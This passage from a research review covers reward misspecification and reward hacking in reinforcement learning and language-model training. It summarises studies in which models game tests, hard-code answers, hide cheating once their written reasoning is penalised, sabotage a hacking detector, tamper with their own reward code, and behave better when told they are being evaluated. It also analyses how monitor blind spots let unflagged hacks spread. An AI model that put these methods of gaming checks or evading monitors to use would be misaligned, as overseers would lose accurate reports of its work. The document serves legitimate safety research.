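Another remedy is more exploration. When comparing the current policy with the reference would reveal too little, the full PBRR algorithm can compare two other policies instead. It keeps the set of policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and chooses the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

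The researchers switched this option off in the experiments on the four tasks, because such a set is intractable to compute for neural-network rewards. They tried it only on random problems with six states and 729 policies. Even there, they had to narrow the theoretical margin of uncertainty greatly, because otherwise the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The version that did well on the four tasks therefore has the weakness in the second example. It has only a weaker guarantee that, under strong assumptions, it will do at least as well as the reference once the policy stops changing.

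### Bad starting rewards and noisy answers

PBRR needs a proxy that contains some information about the task. When the researchers replaced the tomato proxy with a neural network with random weights, the method did not recover near-optimal behaviour. One likely reason is that a random reward ranks many pairs correctly by chance, and L⁺ then preserves meaningless values. The researchers suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

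Noisier answers also lowered performance in the tomato task. The researchers added noise by dividing every difference in return by a constant before drawing the answers. Performance fell with a constant of 2 but did not change with a constant of 1.1. A constant of 2 reduces the judge's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, for example.

These tests vary the amount of noise but not its form. The simulated judge and the learner used the same Bradley–Terry model and the same discount factor, so the learner modeled the judge's errors exactly. Real people may share a bias, such as overlooking slow harm to a patient, and more answers would only reinforce it. People would also have to compare whole episodes. Even if each comparison took only the three to five seconds that contractors needed for the short clips used by Christiano and colleagues, one round of the pandemic task would take five to nine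 hours.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared whole episodes partly because research on human preferences had found that the sum of rewards over a short clip predicts people's choices poorly. People seem to judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available, which is hard to calculate in these simulators. Using whole episodes avoids assuming that people judge clips by their summed reward, but makes it harder to learn which step made a run worse.

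The tuning also used information that a designer would lack. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using preferences over runs, some of which came from a policy trained on the true reward. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so this does not obviously favour PBRR, but it is unclear how well any of the methods would work if a designer had to tune them without such runs.

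### Smaller corrections for robots

Cao and colleagues tested their residual method on robot tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. Their correction is a neural network that outputs a value between −1 and 1 at each step, and they scale down any written reward that varies too widely for it. The bound keeps the correction small without anyone having to judge which behaviours the proxy ranked correctly, but it also prevents the correction from cancelling an error much larger than its range.

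They ran eight tasks with ten seeds each, again with simulated answers, and their method learned faster than PEBBLE, which learns its reward from preferences alone. On two tasks used to isolate the effect of the correction, training on the written reward by itself succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised success to 100%.

The method worked even when the written reward had the wrong sign. The network receives the written reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values go with better behaviour and reverse the sign. The method reached 100% success at pressing a button, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE on a door-unlocking task.

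These results seem to conflict with the method's failure at watering tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robots did well because their written rewards already led them towards the goal, but that cannot explain the result with the reversed reward. The choice of comparisons may also matter. Cao and colleagues drew theirs from stored experience throughout training and used up to 5,000 answers on the button task. A robot that has tried many movements, including bad ones, supplies more varied pairs than an agent that always walks to the same sprinkler.

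One of their written rewards did contain an exploitable incentive. GPT-5 wrote it for a walking robot, adding separate scores for speed, height and upright posture. A robot standing still at the right height could get about half of the maximum, whereas the true reward, which multiplies posture by speed, would give it about a sixth. Using GPT-5's reward, the residual method still trained the robot to walk, but more slowly than when it used a simple reward for staying upright.

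Cao and colleagues also tested mistakes that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model by reversing some answers at random, however obvious the right choice was. On the button task with 10% of answers reversed, learning from preferences alone succeeded 16% of the time, and adding a hand-written reward raised this to 98.8%. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2.3% and 46%. The hand-written reward made errors less damaging but could not compensate when there were many.

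The researchers also had five volunteers answer 400 questions for each run of a window-opening task, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls, which would be impossible if nobody knew the true reward. Even so, in the kind of comparison the researchers give as an example, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated judge would usually have chosen the clip with the higher total.

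### Asking why a behaviour is wrong

A preference indicates which run is better but not why, so the learner has to guess how far a fault extends. ITERS, an earlier method described in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), gets this information from the user. At intervals during training, the user sees the agent's highest-scoring runs, marks a bad stretch and explains the problem by pointing to a feature or to the actions, or by writing a simple rule.

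In one ITERS task, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid. The faulty reward subtracts 1 for each step forward but nothing for turning, so the agent turns on the spot forever. The user marks four consecutive turns as undesirable and gives the actions as the reason. ITERS then creates 10,000 variants that keep the four turns and randomize everything else, such as the agent's position. A neural network trained on these variants supplies a penalty, which grows if the user marks the same behaviour again. Because the agent's position varies in the training data, the penalty applies to turning in circles anywhere, even though the user saw it in only one place.

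The explanation gives information that Yu and colleagues found missing in program repair, where tests generated from a faulty program could not show how far a bug extended. It also reduces the feedback needed. ITERS needed an average of three marked stretches on the grid and about four in a stock-ordering task, but 123 in a driving task where the agent could change lanes too often in many different ways.

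But the user was again a program, and it always gave the right explanation. In the stock-ordering task, its explanation was that an agent should not order more than five times a week, which is exactly the rule the reward had left out. Anyone who can state that rule could probably write the penalty by hand. A wrong explanation would spread the penalty to acceptable behaviour just as efficiently.

The weight of the penalty also mattered. In the driving task, a weight of 2 reduced lane changes to the intended level, but weights of 0.5 and 1 did not within 50 rounds. On the grid, a weight of 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0.2. Gajcin and colleagues tried different weights by hand and compared the results with agents trained on the true reward.

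### Treating the written reward as evidence

PBRR, the residual method and ITERS all start from a written reward and change it. Inverse reward design, the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, leaves it unchanged and treats it as evidence about the true reward, using this model of how designers choose what to write:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return, in the test environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces).

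A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this model of the designer into a probability for each possible true reward. In one approximation, the system trains an agent on the written reward in that environment and treats the agent's behaviour as β demonstrations of what the designer wants.

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Reward functions that give lava a value of −10, 0 or +10 would all have produced the same behaviour during testing, so the written reward gives no information about which value is right. Suppose also that reaching the target adds 10 to the score and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes six. If lava counts as 0, the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 4.

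The direct route is still worth 6 on average, so uncertainty alone does not change the robot's choice. The researchers therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards drawn from the inferred distribution. The direct route could be worth as little as −4, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The benefit was smaller when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

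A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it would go around the unfamiliar square even if the square held gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect it will be important to ask the designer further questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system asks the designer to choose between candidate rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and infers one true reward from all of them.

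Inverse reward design addresses a different problem from PBRR. It protects a robot in situations the designer never tested, assuming that the written reward worked in the situations the designer did test. That assumption is false for the traffic and tomato proxies, which produce bad behaviour in the same environment where the designer trains the agent. Treating the blocked ramp as a demonstration of what the designer wants would make matters worse.

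### Which assumptions helped the corrections generalize

PBRR depended most on the proxy reward already being mostly correct. This is why one correction at the sprinkler could restore good behaviour on tomatoes that no preference query had covered, and why the method failed when it started from a random reward.

The assumption that errors are overestimates helped too, but it did not have to be strictly true. The insulin proxy violates it by penalizing treatment that patients need, and PBRR still did best there. The researchers also built a tomato proxy that penalized visits to some of the tomatoes. PBRR eventually repaired it, though it needed more answers than before. In the traffic task, PBRR needed one round to repair a proxy that gave no credit for speed. A third variant, for the pandemic task, is a weaker test than the researchers suggest, because it makes the penalty for critical cases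 20 times smaller. This raises rewards, so the error is an overestimate, as the method assumes.

The importance of each penalty term varied by task. Removing L⁺ did the most damage in the pandemic task, and removing L⁻ did the most in the insulin task. In the traffic and tomato tasks, either term alone was enough.

The reference policy did not have to be good. Performance changed little when the researchers used one with random weights, which they attribute to the variety of situations it visits. The severity of the hacks probably also helped. Standing at a sprinkler or blocking a ramp is so bad that even aimless behaviour can be preferred, and that preference exposes the fault in the reward function. A milder hack could be preferred to a random policy's behaviour, and the comparison would then give PBRR little basis for correcting it.

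## Penalties that reach only what a monitor sees

Comparing whole runs, as PBRR does, would be slow for a language model that produces thousands of answers in training. Developers more often use a faster patch, which is to penalize whatever a monitor flags. This patch is an incomplete fix if the monitor has a blind spot, a class of unwanted behaviour it systematically misses, because that behaviour keeps its full reward, as the word "indeed" did in the banana example.

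### Why another hack takes over

A penalty can even make the unflagged behaviour more frequent, because training reinforces an answer based on how its reward compares with those of other answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a programming problem. Six cheat in a way that the monitor flags, one cheats in a way that it misses, one is an honest solution, and two fail. Without a penalty, eight answers earn 1 and the average is 0.8, so the unflagged cheat is 0.2 above average. If a penalty cancels the reward of the six flagged answers, the average falls to 0.2 and the unflagged cheat is 0.8 above it. Training now reinforces that answer four times as strongly, although its own reward has not changed. (GRPO also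 divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but that is 0.4 in both cases.)

The honest solution gets the same boost. Whether it or cheating becomes dominant depends on how often the model produces each and how reliably each earns the reward. On problems the model cannot solve, only cheating earns the reward.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this choice. An agent can work honestly, cheat overtly, or conceal its cheating. Concealed cheating means any cheating that the monitor detects less often, whatever the reason. Success earns a reward of 1, which the penalty withholds when the monitor detects cheating. The table uses invented numbers. Honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's net reward by 0.1, cheating lowers it by 0.05, and concealment lowers it by another 0.05. The monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 20% of concealed cheating.

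| Action | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest work on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Before the penalty, overt cheating earns the most reward on every task. Afterwards, honest work earns the most on tasks the agent knows it can solve, and concealed cheating earns the most on tasks it knows it cannot. If the agent assigns probability w to a task being unsolvable, honest work has an expected reward of 0.9(1 − w), and concealed cheating earns more once w exceeds 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22. The penalty can therefore restore honest work on easy tasks while producing concealed cheating on hard ones.

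Developers could also fine the agent for detected cheating, on top of withholding the reward. On an unsolvable task, a fine of φ lowers the payoff of concealed cheating to 0.7 − 0.2φ. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, honest work pays −fφ. To make honest work the better choice, the fine has to satisfy

φ > 0.7 / (0.2 − f).

The required fine is 3.5 times the reward if the monitor never flags honest work, and 7 times if it flags 10% of it. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work. The extreme case is a monitor that never flags concealed cheating.

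Nobody has measured these costs and detection rates in the training of a real language model, so the thresholds are exact only within Hochberg's model. Its main prediction, that unflagged hacks replace flagged ones, is easier to test.

### An experiment with a known blind spot

Ward and colleagues gave a monitor a blind spot so that they could count the hacks it missed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an environment that *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can add 44, 19 and 35 to reach a target of 98.

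The model receives a solution file with a blank for the expression and a test file that checks it. It returns both files and earns the full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test. The researchers also ran a separate test that the model could not alter, which showed whether it had solved the puzzle.

The model could cheat in three main ways. It could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check on which numbers the expression uses, or change the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else.

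The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example solutions, a few of which cheated, so that it would find the hacks more consistently. The fine-tuned model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. It replaced the test in 2.0% of all attempts, removed the check in 1.6%, and changed the puzzle in 0.8%. The remaining cheats took other forms.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty led the model to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. Every penalty size the researchers tried gave a similar result, as Hochberg's formula would predict for hacks that the monitor never flags. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

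A blind spot like this could easily arise by accident, because different models use different hacks. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the same kind of examples, edited the test file in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, which was given no examples, always changed the target number instead. A monitor based only on Qwen2.5-7B's hacks could miss all of Qwen2.5-3B's.

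Ward and colleagues also tested their trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, which they had adapted to allow cheating. On problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, a model could cheat by hard-coding, which means writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its code. This had not been possible in the number puzzle.

| Model | Hard-coded answers | Tests that always pass | Other replaced tests |
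|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Trained without a penalty | 31.2% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained with the penalty | 28.8% | 0.4% | 9.6% |

The penalty almost eliminated tests that always pass, even on problems outside the training environment. But the model hard-coded answers, a different kind of hack, about as often as one trained without a penalty. The rates for the trained models are averages over three training runs, and the 28.8% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

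### Routing updates instead of changing the reward

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), uses the same monitor but does not change the reward. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Both sets are active while the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags the attempt, training updates only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

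The model will later run without the forget set, so the researchers also train it that way some of the time. For the number puzzle, they did this on LeetCode problems in an environment with no way to cheat.

With both sets active, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts, while the unflagged kinds of hack stayed rare. Deleting the forget set reduced all hacking to 1.6% of attempts, below the model's initial 4.7%. In a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop to 1.6% depended on the routing.

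GRAFT prevented unflagged hacks partly because it still fully rewarded the flagged ones. The model gained nothing by switching from replacing tests to another hack, and everything it learned from replacing tests went into neurons that the researchers later deleted.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks, including the one that rewards filler words. In some of these tasks, the model produced unflagged hacks throughout training, and those hacks updated both sets of neurons, yet deleting the forget set still removed most of the hacking. The forget set may already have made such hacks likely, so that reinforcing them changed the retain set very little, or the updates may have strengthened hacking features that the forget set already contained. Ward and colleagues say their evidence on both explanations is limited.

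They also tried GRAFT without reinforcement learning, training a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts cheated, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those as hacks. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Before this training, the model cheated on about 30% of them, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, and the differences between methods were less clear. The experiment used only one training run per method.

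GRAFT works only if flagged and unflagged hacks have something in common. After reinforcement learning on number puzzles, but before the researchers deleted the forget set, the model cheated on about 40% of LeetCode problems, up from 11.5% before the training. It cheated mostly by hard-coding, a hack it had never practised, so its tendency to cheat had spread beyond the hacks it learned in training. But the effect disappeared in four of five other versions of the prompts, so the connection between the hacks may be fragile.

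GRAFT can also prevent a model from learning the intended task. In one sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, even where the hack earned nothing, so it never produced an honest answer that training could reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better there. When only half of the number puzzles allowed cheating, GRAFT lost its advantage and only matched inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training and drops that instruction afterwards.

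Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, so their experiments do not show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules. A language model monitor might have less predictable blind spots.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can check this reasoning for signs of a hack that the answer alone would not reveal. But if developers penalize the model for what it writes there, it can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the hack.

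Google found evidence of this in one of its own training runs, a small one that did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

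During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, this share stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The 61% figure overstates how many hacks disappeared from the written reasoning. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

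Hochberg describes an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, flagged cheating. After limited training, the model was more capable and better behaved than one trained without the penalty. With prolonged training, however, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. A penalty can therefore seem to work at first because the hacks it misses are still rare.

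### From chat to agentic tasks

A blind spot can also be a whole type of situation that safety training never covers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in programming environments used to train Anthropic's model Claude, after the researchers had given them information about how to cheat. Hochberg recounts that the models then misbehaved in other ways too. When the researchers asked the model in their main experiment to write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials.

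The researchers then applied standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The models behaved well in chat-like evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. This fix was also incomplete, but it missed a kind of situation rather than a kind of hack.

In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks they could exploit in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user to altering the code that computed their own reward. There too, retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks made it less likely to tamper with its reward later, but did not eliminate the tampering.

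Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation. If a model can distinguish safety training from training on tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. It loses no reward by doing so, and it can still break the rules on tasks when that earns more reward. More safety training of the same kind would not remove the incentive to break them there.

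A small test of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is consistent with this but does not establish the cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found almost no cheating in most of the environments, which were built to tempt models to cheat. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the findings tentative.

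MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented both the cheating and the broader misalignment by using a classifier to penalize the hacks themselves during training. According to Hochberg, the hacks were blatant and easy to detect, so this penalty missed much less than the chat-based safety training did.

### Random errors and blind spots

A monitor that makes many mistakes can still suppress hacking if it doesn't consistently miss one kind of hack. In the clearest example, *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in an environment with one loophole, which let the model's code overwrite the function that ran the tests. After normal training, the model cheated on about 79% of problems. It almost never cheated before training or after training without the loophole.

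The researchers tested four types of monitor:

- a perfect one, with access to the true test results;
- the same monitor with some verdicts reversed, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time;
- a probe, which looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity;
- another language model acting as a judge.

They used each monitor either for a penalty, which subtracted the full reward for a correct answer from the reward of any flagged answer, or for screening, which left flagged answers out of training. They ran each combination three times.

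Penalties usually worked. Those based on the perfect monitor and the probe reduced cheating to about zero, although only about 80% of the probe's verdicts during training were correct. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and its penalty still limited cheating. Cheating exceeded 20% in only one penalty run, which used the 90% monitor, compared with four of the screening runs.

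Lower accuracy had another cost. The less accurate monitors penalized more honest answers, and the models learned less about programming.

A short calculation shows why these errors did less damage than the blind spot in the GRAFT experiment. Suppose a monitor is right with probability a, whatever the answer, and the penalty is λ. On a problem that the model cannot solve, a hack earns 1 − aλ on average, while an honest failure earns −(1 − a)λ. The honest failure does better if

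λ(2a − 1) > 1.

Any penalty above 1.25 is enough with a monitor that is 90% accurate, but at 70% accuracy the penalty has to exceed 2.5. A larger penalty can make up for random errors but not for a blind spot, where the monitor never flags the hack.

The researchers' penalty was 1, so by this calculation cheating should still have raised the model's expected reward on problems it could not solve. In the one penalty run that failed, they found that the monitor missed some hacks and that the penalty may have been too small. In most runs, cheating probably stayed low because it started at only 0.09% of answers, which gave training little chance to reinforce it. The runs lasted only 200 steps, and longer ones might have turned out differently.

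The penalty also affected a related behaviour, in which the model overwrote the test function but still gave a correct answer. These overwrites, which did not count as hacks, became more common with screening, even with a perfect monitor, but barely increased with the penalty. The probe was trained to flag only hacks, yet the model produced at most ten of these harmless overwrites in each run where the penalty used the probe.

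Still, every hack in this environment used the same loophole, which required overwriting the same function. The model could do this to skip the tests, check only a few easy cases, or write incorrect tests that matched its answer. The penalty's effect spread between these variants, but it did not spread in the number puzzle, where the hacks had no single step in common.

Real monitors probably make both random and systematic errors. When cheating rose sharply in *Steering RL Training*, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. It changed little in the other runs. The model may have learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed, though there were too few runs to be sure.

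Hochberg reviews other experiments that also show that the monitor's quality matters. In one, researchers penalized models for answers that a lie detector flagged. Models evaded a less accurate detector and deceived in more than 85% of their responses, but answered honestly when the detector was more accurate. They also answered honestly when the researchers added a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the same kind of limit that protected policies in *Correlated Proxies*.

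Larger penalties can help when a monitor catches enough of the cheating. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs in which models earned a reward for passing a visible programming test, minus a penalty based on a probe for deception. A pass rate more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all the tests suggested that a model was exploiting the visible one.

| Size of penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
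|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 |
| 1 | 46 of 86 |
| 3 | 31 of 90 |
| 10 | 13 of 90 |

The share of such runs fell from 72% to 14%. The probe could respond to several forms of deception, whereas Ward and colleagues' monitor detected only one kind of hack.

Developers can avoid depending on detection by removing the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the test that a hack exploits. In the invented example from Hochberg's model, concealed cheating would then yield −0.10 whether or not the monitor caught it. Developers could also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. A reward of 0.8 would exceed the 0.70 from concealed cheating, but they would have to check some of the reports so that the agent does not give up on tasks it could solve.

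## When the reward is itself a test suite

Developers often train coding models on real software issues and reward a patch if it passes the project's tests. The proxy reward is then a test suite, so a wrong patch that passes is both an overfitting patch and a reward hack. The patch need not be a deliberate shortcut, because a mistake that the tests miss gets the same reward. Developers repair such a reward by adding or changing tests.

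When the reward is a test suite, researchers usually have a gold patch for each task, an advantage that most reward designers lack. The gold patch is one solution that the tests must accept, and researchers can compare the behaviour of other patches with it. But it does not show what a correct reward would be, since that would be a test suite that accepts every correct patch and rejects all others.

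### How often tests reward a wrong patch

Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, gives a model the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. As in program repair, some tests fail on the original code and others check that working behaviour hasn't broken, and a patch has to pass them all.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily such tests accept a wrong patch. For each of 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, an attacking model received the issue, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

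Some passing patches could have been correct, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch. If the code differed, another model wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks where results differ on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
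| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. Some exploits detected the test and behaved correctly only while it ran, and others hard-coded the values the test checked.

The tests are the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rates in the middle column may be too high, because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be valid. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found a clear hack for only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The last row is closest to training because the model does not see the gold patch in either case, although a model in training gets many more attempts.

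The comparison with the gold patch prevented a large error, because 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing "exploits" without the excerpt were the gold patch. When a fix is short, solving the issue may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

The attacking models had been told to cheat. To find out what kinds of patches pass tests in ordinary work, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded attempts that had served as training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. All of their patches had passed the tests. Rajan set aside patches that matched the gold patch and compared the behaviour of 873 others, each from a different task.

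| Result | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to a model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches that differed on an input from the issue, the reviewer judged 60 wrong and 91 harmless, often because only the order or formatting of the output had changed, and could not decide about 18. A second model reviewed the same patches without seeing those verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. The same method gave 5.4% on R2E-Gym, another training set. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained by imitating these attempts, not by reinforcement learning, but in both methods the tests determine which behaviour the model learns from.

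No person labelled any of these training patches. In a related study, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and concluded that many would not be merged. However, a maintainer can also reject a patch that works, for example because the code is hard to read.

Pass rates alone are not enough to identify weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap arose because tasks that are easy to hack also tend to be easy to solve.

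### Two conditions for a new test

If a test is meant to block an exploit, the gold patch must pass it and the exploit must fail it. Developers can check both conditions by running the test on each patch.

| Gold patch | Exploit | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The test meets both conditions |
| Passes | Passes | The test does not block the exploit |
| Fails | Fails | The test blocks the exploit and the correct fix |
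| Fails | Passes | The test rewards the exploit over the correct fix |

Tests written by language models often fail the first condition. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write 111 tests to repair 11 tasks. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

Asking a model whether a test works is a poor substitute for running it. Rajan had a model judge whether each test would block its exploit, then ran the tests to check. In three of the four runs, a filter first discarded tests that failed on the gold patch. Rajan could check 42 of the judge's favourable verdicts in those runs, and 16 (38%) were still wrong because the exploit also passed the test. In the run without the filter, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

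Rajan's software had faults too. In the filtered runs, an indexing error meant that 19 of the 20 exploits the tests targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified. A script also applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message, and neither did the faulty scripts that had inflated GenProg's results.

After fixing these problems, Rajan extended the search for wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data and found 324. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that met both conditions when Rajan ran it, but no test did so for the other 34.

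Meeting both conditions does not rule out exploits that nobody has found. In the earlier online shop example, the correct fix waives the delivery fee on orders of 50 euros or more, and a wrong one waives it on orders above 40. A new test that expects a fee on an order of 45 euros passes with the correct fix and fails with the wrong one. But a patch that waives the fee on orders of 50 euros or more and on orders below 10 would pass every test, because none of them covers an order that small.

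More generally, if A is the set of patches that pass the old tests, then after developers add a test t,

patches that still pass = A ∩ {patches that pass t}.

Adding a test can only shrink the set of patches that pass, so it cannot let in a new exploit. The two conditions establish that one known exploit now fails and one known correct patch still passes, but they don't check any other patch.

Another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, still had exploitable tasks after extensive repairs. Its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. The model found exploits for 23. For each of these, Rajan has since produced a test that meets both conditions, but a stronger attacker might find exploits in other tasks, or new ones in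 these.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test can meet both conditions and still be too strict. Suppose the shop's gold patch prints "Delivery: 4.90" for the 45-euro order, and the new test requires exactly that text. The wrong fix, which charges nothing, fails the test, but so does a correct patch that prints "Delivery fee: 4.90". In training, the model would get no reward for that correct patch, so repairing the reward would have caused a regression.

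Correct patches often differ from the developers' own. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that researchers had judged correct, and 45 of them had different code from the developers' version. Some changed a different part of the program.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SWE-ABS* when they strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code connected with each fix. GPT-5 also wrote subtly wrong versions of the gold patch, called mutants, and then more tests to reject any mutant that still passed.

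One Django task was to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The original tests used only text passwords, and a new test used a number. The new test rejected 25 patches that did not convert the number to text. In total, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) previously accepted patches from 30 leading coding systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

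To guard against overly strict tests, three models voted on whether each mutant behaved the same as the gold patch. If a test rejected a mutant voted equivalent, GPT-5 rewrote the test to be less specific.

This did not catch everything, and when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the gold patch. They revised or removed the faulty checks before calculating the results above. Those 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, so the 19.8% depends partly on how well the researchers corrected the tests.

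Many of the benchmark's original tests were too strict as well. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified to reduce this problem, and software engineers had screened 1,699 tasks to choose the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

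- 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details. One imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description left out. In one case, the developers had fixed three issues together and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, that share would be about 16%.

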